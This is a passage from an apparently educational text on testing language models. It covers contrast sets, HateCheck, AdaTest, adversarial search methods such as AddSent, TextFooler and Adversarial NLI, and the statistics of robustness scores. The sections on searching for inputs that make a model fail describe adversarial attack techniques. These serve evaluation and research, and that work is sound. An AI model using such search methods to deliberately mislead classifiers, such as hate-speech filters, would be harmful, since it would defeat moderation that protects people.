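Testers can avoid the stilted sentences of templates by starting from real examples. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits that change the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one benchmark, the model must work out the order of two events in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order and leaves nearly everything else in place, including any cue a model might use as a shortcut.

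The experts who make the edits also supply the new labels. Gardner and colleagues recommend that these experts be the people who built the benchmark, and that they not look at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then become biased towards that model's particular behaviour. For most of their ten benchmarks, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours.

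They tested strong models of the time. DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, uses F1 in the first two columns of results, and the other figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Statements about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
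| DROP | Arithmetic on a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The last column is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Gardner and colleagues call this contrast consistency, but despite the name, a model that always repeats its answer would score badly. Scores can't be compared across benchmarks because an IMDb set has one edit and a BoolQ set has about five, which gives the model more chances to fail.

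Each edited IMDb review has the opposite label from the original, so a model that gets only one of them right has given both the same label. If the originals were typical of the test set, the model hardly ever got both wrong, so in about 22% of the pairs it gave both reviews the same label despite the change in meaning.

Harder questions could also explain the lower scores, so the researchers who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original and 100 edited examples from each of four benchmarks. Their scores fell by only 0.4 points on IMDb. On Quoref, a test of what names and pronouns refer to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop. All these models are long out of date, and their scores are only of historical interest.

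### HateCheck

Platforms that remove hateful posts automatically need a suite of tests, such as *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). To decide what to test, the researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, and combined the interviewees' concerns with earlier research into a list of 59 abilities. They kept 29 that they could test with a single English text and a clear label. They dropped humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

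Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful posts, such as threats or misspelt insults. The other 11 contain harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Most of the 3,901 cases came from templates. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five annotators per case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers discarded the other 22 cases and all those made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

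They tested two versions of BERT, each trained on a different set of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The figures are percentages correct, from around the end of 2020:

| Posts | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful posts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless posts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
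| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught the most hate, but it also flagged most posts that argued against hate. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labelled nearly everything harmless, which would be easy to miss in a suite without hateful counterparts. The first BERT got only 35% of the template cases about women right, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups, although the sentences differed only in the name of the group.

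Perspective's overall accuracy was 76.6% on a suite in which 69% of the posts are hateful. In the tweets that the researchers used to train BERT, only 5–6% were. If 5% of the suite's posts were hateful, the same accuracy on hateful and harmless posts would give an overall accuracy of about 50%. Few harmless posts look as much like hate as the suite's do, so we can't conclude that Perspective misjudges half of ordinary posts. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff score for labelling a post hateful, which the researchers set at 50%.

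*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases. The multilingual suite leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so it can't test for one of the main failures in English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

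### AdaTest and the propose-and-check loop

Interviews widen a suite beyond its authors' imagination, but they are slow. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, use a language model to propose the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, works in rounds:

1. The user chooses a topic, such as negation, and supplies a few tests.
2. The program puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, usually with those the target model came closest to failing near the end, and collects 25 to 150 new ones.
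3. It runs the target model on the new tests and sorts them, with the likeliest failures first.
4. The user reads the top few, rejects any that have the wrong expected answer or stray from the topic, and keeps the rest.
5. The tests that the user kept go into the next prompt.

The user therefore checks the label of every test that enters the suite. In one round, GPT-3 generated a test saying that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user ignored that test. Over several rounds, a user can move from a test the model passes to one it fails. One sentiment model gave "This is not good" a score of 0 for positive, but the user eventually reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model scored 0.94.

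AdaTest also found failures that CheckList had missed. Sentences like "I am a black woman" had passed on all three commercial services, and Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that this didn't prove the services were fair. Starting from such sentences, AdaTest found in one round that Microsoft's service classified "I am a racial minority" as negative.

Ten experts each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, using either AdaTest or CheckList, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another trial, 24 Americans without technical training looked for inoffensive political opinions that Perspective rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the opinions themselves and watched the score change. They always used AdaTest second, so practice could explain some of the difference, but the researchers estimate that it accounts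 for a factor of 2.5 at most.

Half of these people were progressives and half conservatives, and everyone wrote opinions for both sides. Six other people then judged whether they might post the opinions written for their own side. They accepted about twice as many from writers who shared their politics as from writers on the other side. The reliability of a label check is therefore limited by how well the checker knows the people concerned. A later version of the tool, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), lets the user mark a result "Not sure".

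AdaTest's output can't give a meaningful failure rate, because users see only the tests most likely to fail. It can also mislead comparisons between models. Google's service at first passed all the immigration tests that users had collected while testing Microsoft's, but one more round aimed at Google's produced failures such as "I am an immigrant myself".

### Generated tests for current models

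A question to a chat model may have several correct answers, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out. Recent methods therefore often pair each generated input with a description of the behaviour to look for, and often have a second model check for it.

In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash writes ten inputs for each behaviour. The researchers collect ten responses to each input, and a judge model decides which of the 100 responses show the behaviour. The researchers also report results with other judges. As with templates, 100 responses to ten inputs are much weaker evidence than responses to 100 different inputs. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a model writes each question together with one answer that shows a trait, such as gratitude, and one that shows its opposite, so the same model also supplies the labels.

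*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the expected behaviour from developers' own documents. Its tool, LEST, turns published claims (for example, that a model refuses harmful requests) into prompts and varies their wording. This gives the tester a standard that the developer can hardly dispute. Someone still has to decide whether a response breaks the claim, and the suite doesn't cover weaknesses that the developer never mentioned.

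Human checks of generated tests can be limited. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), five models wrote test tasks for conversational agents, three judge models rated them, and one person then rated 50 of them. Rank correlations between this person's ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.32 means that they put about 66% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Because only one person rated the tasks, we also can't tell how closely two people would have agreed. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends using a model as only one check, alongside fixed rules, reference answers and human judgement.

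A model can check its own tests, but this catches only some mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined whether ten models accept their own outputs when asked to evaluate them. Gemini 2.5, for instance, wrote an example meant to have certain attributes, then rejected it for lacking some of them. Such a disagreement means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a model that mistakes "I can't fault this kettle" for a complaint may write the wrong label and then approve it.

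It may also never write such a sentence, and no check of the finished tests will reveal the omission. The invented shop could look for gaps by collecting fifty real reviews that its staff have had to reclassify and counting how many involve a problem the suite already covers.

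## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

A search uses a model's answers to find inputs that make it fail, whereas templates and random typing errors produce test inputs without using those answers.

Suppose a shop has 100 reviews that its classifier gets right, and a program that can misspell each one in 50 ways. For 60 of the reviews, exactly one of the 50 misspellings changes the classifier's answer, and for the other 40, none does. If the shop tries one random misspelling per review, it should expect about one failure (60 × 1/50 = 1.2). If it tries all 50, it will find a failure for 60 reviews, which leaves a worst-case accuracy of 40%.

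Both results are correct. The random sample estimates how often such misspellings cause errors, if customers make each of them about equally often. The search finds the reviews that have a harmful misspelling, even if nobody is likely to type it.

### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a model correctly answered "John Elway" from the original paragraph. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

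Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
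4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar separately, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer. Then run the model on each remaining version and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

They scored the answers with F1, SQuAD's measure of word overlap, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included:

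F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "John Elway" and the model answers "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80 out of 100. The answer "Jeff Dean" gets an F1 of 0.

On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang added whichever approved sentence hurt each model most. When they added an approved sentence at random instead, the average was 46.6. About three-quarters of the drop therefore came from having any such sentence in the paragraph, and the other ten points came from choosing the worst one. Even the random version doesn't estimate ordinary performance, because Wikipedia paragraphs don't usually end with a sentence designed to resemble the question.

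People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with a random sentence added and 79.5 with the worst one. Much of the drop to 79.5 comes from taking the worst of five attempts, which will include more careless slips than a single attempt. If people slipped on 3% of questions at random, they would slip at least once in five attempts 14% of the time. Randomness in a language model's answers can likewise make a search appear to find more failures, so a tester should run the unedited input just as many times for comparison.

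A second program, AddAny, built ten-word strings without regard to grammar, changing one word at a time to lower the model's expected score. It reduced the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but it could need thousands of model runs per question. Its strings also worked less well on other models than AddSent's readable sentences did. Strings aimed at one version of a model called BiDAF reduced that version's F1 to 2.7 but left two models of a different design at about 50. AddSent's sentences, chosen against the same version of BiDAF, reduced the F1 of all four models to between 33 and 38.

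All these models are older than BERT, so the scores are out of date. In 2026, Chan and colleagues compared searched and random edits on four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They picked positions in Wikipedia text at random and used the model's internal calculations to shortlist 50 replacements for each word or word piece. They then kept the replacement that most increased the model's prediction error. As a control, they put random replacements in the same positions. The searched replacements disrupted the output more in all six models. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the study tested text prediction rather than question answering, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a search would lower a current chat model's accuracy.

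### The four parts of a search

TextAttack builds each search from a goal, constraints, permitted edits and a search method. Its developers used these parts to rebuild 16 published searches.

Take the invented review "Great kettle, boils quickly", which the shop's classifier scores at 0.94 for positive. The goal is to push the score below 0.5, where the label changes to negative. The permitted edits replace a word with one from a list of similar words. The constraints reject a replacement that is a different part of speech or too far from the original in meaning, judging by their embeddings. The search method is greedy, which means that it keeps the best edit at each step and never goes back:

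1. Delete each word in turn to see which ones matter. The score drops to 0.71 without "great" and 0.88 without "quickly", and barely moves without "kettle" or "boils".
2. Try replacements for "great". The constraints reject "large". "Superb" gives 0.95 and "terrific" gives 0.62, so the program keeps "terrific".
3. Try replacements for "quickly". "Rapidly" gives 0.55 and "fast" gives 0.41, so the label changes and the search ends.

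"Terrific kettle, boils fast" is still praise, so the classifier is wrong. The greedy search took nine predictions to find this error, including one for the original review. If each of the four words had ten allowed replacements, the search would need at most 45 predictions, while testing every combination would take 11⁴, or 14,641. However, a greedy search can miss two replacements that cause an error only when made together.

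Real searches have found equally harmless edits. In an example from TextAttack's developers, a version of BERT classified "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After a search replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the model classified the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

### Edits that change the meaning

A model's changed answer counts as a failure only if the edit left the correct answer unchanged, and a search is especially likely to find edits that change it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked the output of two leading search methods. TextFooler searches greedily, while GeneticAttack keeps a pool of edited texts and combines the most promising ones.

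"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" reports human ratings of whether edits by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the original text. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the paper proposes 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one film review, "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the edit changed the review's meaning.

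*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, had reported better results, with people finding the edited texts similar to the originals and still classifying them correctly. The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which also used human judges, likewise found that most search methods fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural text and didn't properly preserve the label.

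Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method and tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required the edited text's embedding to be at least 0.98 similar to the original's, and rejected edits that the grammar checker flagged. The success rate is the share of inputs for which the search finds an edit that changes a right answer. For BERT, it collapsed:

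| Benchmark | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

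Most of the apparent brittleness thus depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude. The word-similarity rule mattered most, and dropping it alone raised the success rate on the single sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. The lower figures aren't BERT's true failure rates, because strict rules also exclude some edits that people would accept, and replacing single words is only one way to rephrase a text. Some failures under the strict rules are real. For example, BERT's answer on "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed when "film" became "films".

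### People who try to fool the model

People can also search for inputs that make a model fail, and they can do more than replace words. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label, such as "entailment", and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probability for each label and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers then checked every example that the model had misclassified.

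One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again with new passages. The first target was BERT, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of all examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and were 8.6% in the third, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round, but only about half in the later rounds, when the models were stronger.

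Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public website for the same method, and added question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For sentiment, workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they started from scratch. Confirmed model errors made up 35% of the sentiment examples and 44% of the hate speech examples. These figures measure how often people succeed when they try to fool a model, so they don't estimate its error rate on ordinary posts.

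### Are such tests fair to every model?

Two review classifiers, A and B, might each get 900 of 1,000 reviews right, with no failures in common. On a test made only of A's failures, A would score 0% and B would score 100%. B would still score 100% if it failed on fifty more of the reviews that A gets right.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that tests built from inputs a model gets wrong reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". They add that this selection can leave out skills the model has already mastered, so the test no longer checks whether other models have them.

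The results of Nie and colleagues fit this objection. On the first-round test, the BERT target scored 0% by design, while RoBERTa with the same training data scored 47.6%, although the two were only about four points apart on MNLI. In the second round, RoBERTa was the target and scored 19.3%. A BERT model with similar training data scored 32.6%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, even though it was weaker on MNLI.

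Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection more widely. (Bowman worked on both papers.) They filtered four existing benchmarks instead of asking people to write examples. Their program trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the text, removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process. They did this with each of 18 models and then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

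The models' ranking depended on which model had filtered the test. Nearly every model dropped several places on the test it had filtered itself, and none rose. Stronger filters also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, so comparisons depended on the most disputed labels.

Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. After filtering with the strongest models, all MNLI scores lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change the order. On two harder benchmarks, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues also looked at tests written by people, including Adversarial NLI, and saw signs of the same bias, but they had too few datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

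Kiela and colleagues reply that a test can stay informative if researchers keep adding rounds against the latest models. They recommend using several models as targets and scoring each new model on all the rounds and on ordinary test sets. They concede that researchers cannot use future models as targets.

New rounds keep a test from becoming too easy, but each round is hardest on the models it targeted, so the test is still unfair. A fair comparison requires testers to spend the same effort trying to fool every model. Bowman and Dahl accept such competitions as an occasional supplement to ordinary benchmarks. In the invented example, people who spent a day trying to fool each classifier would find failures in both.

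### When a search is worth its cost

The number of predictions a search needs depends heavily on the method. With the strict constraints, Morris and colleagues' greedy search used an average of 27 predictions per film-review sentence and succeeded on 10.6% of the sentences. GeneticAttack's method used 4,432 and succeeded on 12.0%. At those rates, GeneticAttack's method would find 14 more failures in 1,000 sentences, but it would use about 4.4 million predictions instead of 27,000. Paying people to search for failures also costs more than ordinary crowd work. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.64 for a validated MNLI example.

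A search is worth doing when simpler tests no longer find failures, or when a single failure could do serious harm. If the shop's hypothetical classifier decides which complaints about electric shocks reach a member of staff, the shop has good reason to search for wordings the classifier misses. Missing a rare wording hardly matters if the classifier is only used for a monthly chart of customer satisfaction.

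A search's success rate doesn't measure how often customers will run into the failures it finds. The rate rises with looser constraints and more attempts, so two rates are comparable only if both searches used the same settings. A rate of zero doesn't prove that the model is safe, because another search method might find failures.

The shop can still use a search to decide what to measure next. If the edited kettle review suggests that the word "terrific" may cause errors, the shop can collect 200 real reviews that contain the word and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

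## Scoring the results and allowing for chance

Suppose the invented shop replaces its classifier with a chat model. It tests the model on 1,000 new reviews, then again on the same reviews with typing errors added. The model gets 900 right the first time and 870 the second:

| | Right with errors added | Wrong with errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong originally | 30 | 70 | 100 |
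| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Sixty answers broke, meaning that they went from right to wrong, and 30 recovered. The shop can turn these counts into several scores:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | How much accuracy did the model lose? | 90% − 87% | 3 points |
| Relative drop | What share of its accuracy did it lose? | 3 / 90 | 3.3% |
| Flip rate | How often did an answer break or recover? | (60 + 30) / 1,000 | 9% |
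| Consistency across the two versions | How often did the label stay the same? | (840 + 70) / 1,000 | 91% |
| Worst-case accuracy | How often was the model right on both versions? | 840 / 1,000 | 84% |

### Absolute and relative drops

The accuracy drop is the easiest to interpret. If customers misspell their reviews about as badly as the program did, the shop can expect three extra errors per 100 reviews. But the drop would also be 3 points if 30 answers had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

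Researchers use the relative drop, also called the performance drop rate, to compare models that start from different levels:

relative drop = 1 − accuracy after the edit / accuracy before it

The relative drop in accuracy can make a serious failure look mild. A model that falls from 30% to 25% on questions with four options has a relative drop of only 17%, although it now does no better than guessing.

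Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that the formula also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 80% to 10% is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 10% to 80% is a "drop" of −700%. The formula is undefined when the original score is zero, which matters because researchers often calculate the relative drop for each item and then average. In the shop's test, they would have to discard the 100 reviews that the model originally got wrong, including the 30 recoveries. The average would then be 60/900, or 6.7%, twice the figure from the totals.

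Readers should also check which formula a paper used. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) print the ratio inverted, as original over transformed, which would turn the shop's 3.3% drop into −3.4%. This is probably a misprint, since they say that higher values mean greater sensitivity.

Ackerman and colleagues prefer Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

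h = 2 arcsin √(accuracy after) − 2 arcsin √(accuracy before)

They divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. The fall from 80% to 10% then scores −0.5 and the rise scores +0.5. The shop's result is −0.03, which is too close to zero to meet the usual threshold for even a small effect. The measure is fairer than the relative drop but harder to use, because the shop can't easily translate −0.03 into a number of misread reviews.

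On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Ackerman and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B had an average h of −0.04 when gains and losses could cancel out, and 0.15 when they ignored the direction of each change. Much of the change was therefore hidden in the first average. However, a measure that ignores direction needs to be compared with results on unchanged prompts, because random changes in the answers can only raise it.

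### Comparing the same items

The shop's drop of 3 points comes from one sample of 1,000 reviews, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. To calculate it, the shop gives each review a difference d, which is 1 if the answer broke, −1 if it recovered and 0 if neither happened. The average of d is the drop. The average of d² is the flip rate, so

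variance of d = flip rate − drop² = 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891

standard error = √(0.0891 / 1,000) = 0.94 points

The 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. If the shop ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as if they came from different reviews, it would get

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 1.43 points

and an interval from 0.2 to 5.8. Pairing is more precise because an easy review tends to be easy in both versions, so much of the luck in which reviews the shop happened to sample cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this as a "free" gain in precision and recommends it for comparisons between models that answer the same questions.

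McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If the typing errors made no difference to accuracy, an answer that changed would be as likely to recover as to break, and the 90 changes would split about 45 to 45. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a value of 10 or more only about once in 600 tests. When few answers change, it is better to calculate the probability directly, treating each change as a coin toss. If only seven answers had changed and six of them had broken, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

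A reader who knows only a published accuracy and the number of items can often estimate the paired standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, this error is close to √(a(1 − a) / n), where a is one model's accuracy and n is the number of items. For the shop, the formula gives 0.95 points, almost the same as the real figure. However, the formula is for comparing different models, and an edit that changes few answers will have a smaller standard error than it gives.

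The shop can also work out in advance how many reviews it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the 5% level, Miller's formula for sample size reduces to

items needed = 7.85 × variance of d / drop²

Detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 780 reviews. A drop of 1 point at the same flip rate takes about 7,000, so many small benchmarks can't reliably detect the effects that testers use them to look for.

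Making more versions of each review doesn't solve this. With five misspelt versions per review, the shop has 5,000 results but still only 1,000 reviews. It should average the five results for each review and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. If the model always got all five versions of a review right or all five wrong, treating them as separate reviews would make the standard error less than half its proper size. The same problem affects benchmarks with several questions about one text. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

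### The noise floor

A chat model's answers can vary from run to run, so the shop also needs to know the noise floor, which is the flip rate between two runs on exactly the same reviews.

Suppose 60 answers flip when the shop reruns the original reviews, and 60 also flip when it reruns the misspelt ones. Randomness alone would then produce about two-thirds of the 90 flips. One simple explanation is that the typing errors reliably broke 30 answers, while another 30 broke and 30 recovered at random. The drop of 3 points still holds, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel out, but the shop can't claim that misspelling affects 9% of answers.

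This subtraction has an exact meaning. Let p be the probability that the model gets a review right in its original form, and q the probability that it gets the misspelt version right. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the misspelt version with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from this leaves

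(p − q)²

The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared change in the probability of a right answer. The shop's excess of 3% could come from 30 reviews that went from always right to always wrong, or from 120 reviews whose probability rose or fell by 50 percentage points. Rerunning each review more times would show which of these happened.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so changing it can make the model behave differently in the test than it will for users. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 100%. Its expected accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question above 50% right and the rest wrong,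 and its accuracy rises to 75%.

Averaging several runs reduces the variance of a score without changing the model's behaviour. If the chances of a right answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging two runs cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise, and found that prediction noise is usually larger when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the models' results question by question reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

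Some benchmark builders run a test several times and report only the spread of the scores. That spread reflects prediction noise, which is the variation between runs on the same questions, but leaves out data noise, which is the variation that would come from using different questions. With few runs, it also estimates prediction noise poorly. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on each question's results.

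### Several versions of each item

Worst-case accuracy gives a model credit for an item only if it is right on every version:

worst-case accuracy = average over items of (lowest score on any version of the item)

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Stanford framework HELM, measures robustness by worst-case performance. An evaluator transforms each input in several ways, keeps the lowest score for that input and averages these scores over all inputs. HELM doesn't include a search for harmful edits, which its developers considered infeasible, so the lowest score comes from a set of ready-made edits. The measure suits a user who needs the right answer however they phrase the question. Like the success rate of such a search, it doesn't predict how often users will see errors.

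A model's worst-case score falls as testers add versions. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each version, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right on all 24 versions is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same versions.

Strict consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version, has the same problem. Like an invariance test, it also gives credit for repeating the same wrong answer. Studies define consistency differently. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, report the share of questions on which all 12 wordings lead to the same verdict, right or wrong, whereas Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the answers themselves. If a model gets every wording of a question wrong but gives different wrong answers, only the first definition counts it as consistent.

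Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran nine open models under 24 settings, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. On IMDb film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and gave the same answer under all 24 settings for 81–94% of the reviews. The researchers compare this consistency with a chance level of 33–54%, calculated as above from each model's accuracy.

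The 29% chance level is easy to beat because it assumes that every review is equally hard. Suppose the wording has no effect on a model, which always gets 90 of 100 reviews right and guesses on the other ten. Its accuracy is 95%, and its strict consistency is about 90%, far above the chance level. Running one unchanged prompt 24 times would give a better comparison.

Models with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only 100 questions, but a 22-point gap would rarely arise by chance.

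### Reporting the largest drop

Testers who try several edits and report only the most damaging one exaggerate its effect, just as they would by reporting only the weakest of many slices. Suppose the shop tries six edits that make no difference on average, and each measured drop has a standard error of 0.94 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the six drops will average about 1.2 points. With three edits it will average about 0.8. The inflation is smaller, but still present, if the shop compares every edit with the same original run, because the drops then share some of the same error.

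For their headline figures in Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop in each group of edits. Their word-level group has six edits, while each of the others has three. Claude Opus 4.5's largest word-level drop was 6.5 points, and its average drop over the six edits was 3.2. The larger figure fairly measures the damage from the worst edit but overstates the damage from a typical one.

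Romanou and colleagues also give 95% intervals. To calculate them, they drew six benchmarks at random from their six, with repeats allowed, recalculated the result, and did this 10,000 times. The intervals show how much the averages depend on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much the drops would change if the models answered the same questions again.

### Whether the ranking changes

Someone choosing between models may care less about the size of a drop than about whether a different wording would change their choice. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of K models:

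ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (K(K² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. If two neighbouring models swap places, each moves by one rank and the squared rank differences sum to 2. This lowers ρ to 0.80 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven, so the same swap looks much worse in a small comparison.

Hua and colleagues calculate ρ for every pair of their 12 wordings and average the results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was 0.90 across all seven models and 0.50 across the four open ones, using the same grader both times. Adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker than the others raises the correlation without making the ranking of models with similar scores more reliable.

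Rank correlation also doesn't account for the distances between scores. Two models half a point apart can swap places by chance, and this affects the correlation as much as a swap between models ten points apart. Before attributing a swap to the wording, a tester should check whether the paired interval for the difference between the two models includes zero.

### Splitting the variance between items and prompts

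Brittlebench's other main measure is the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from changes in the prompt. The rest comes from some items being harder than others. To derive it, write Y = 1 if the model gets an item right under a particular version and Y = 0 if it doesn't. Let a be the model's accuracy on that item across all versions, and A its accuracy over all items and versions. Then

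Y − A = (a − A) + (Y − a)

Square both sides and average over everything. The product of the two brackets drops out, because Y − a averages to zero within each item. This leaves

A(1 − A) = average of (a − A)² + average of a(1 − a)

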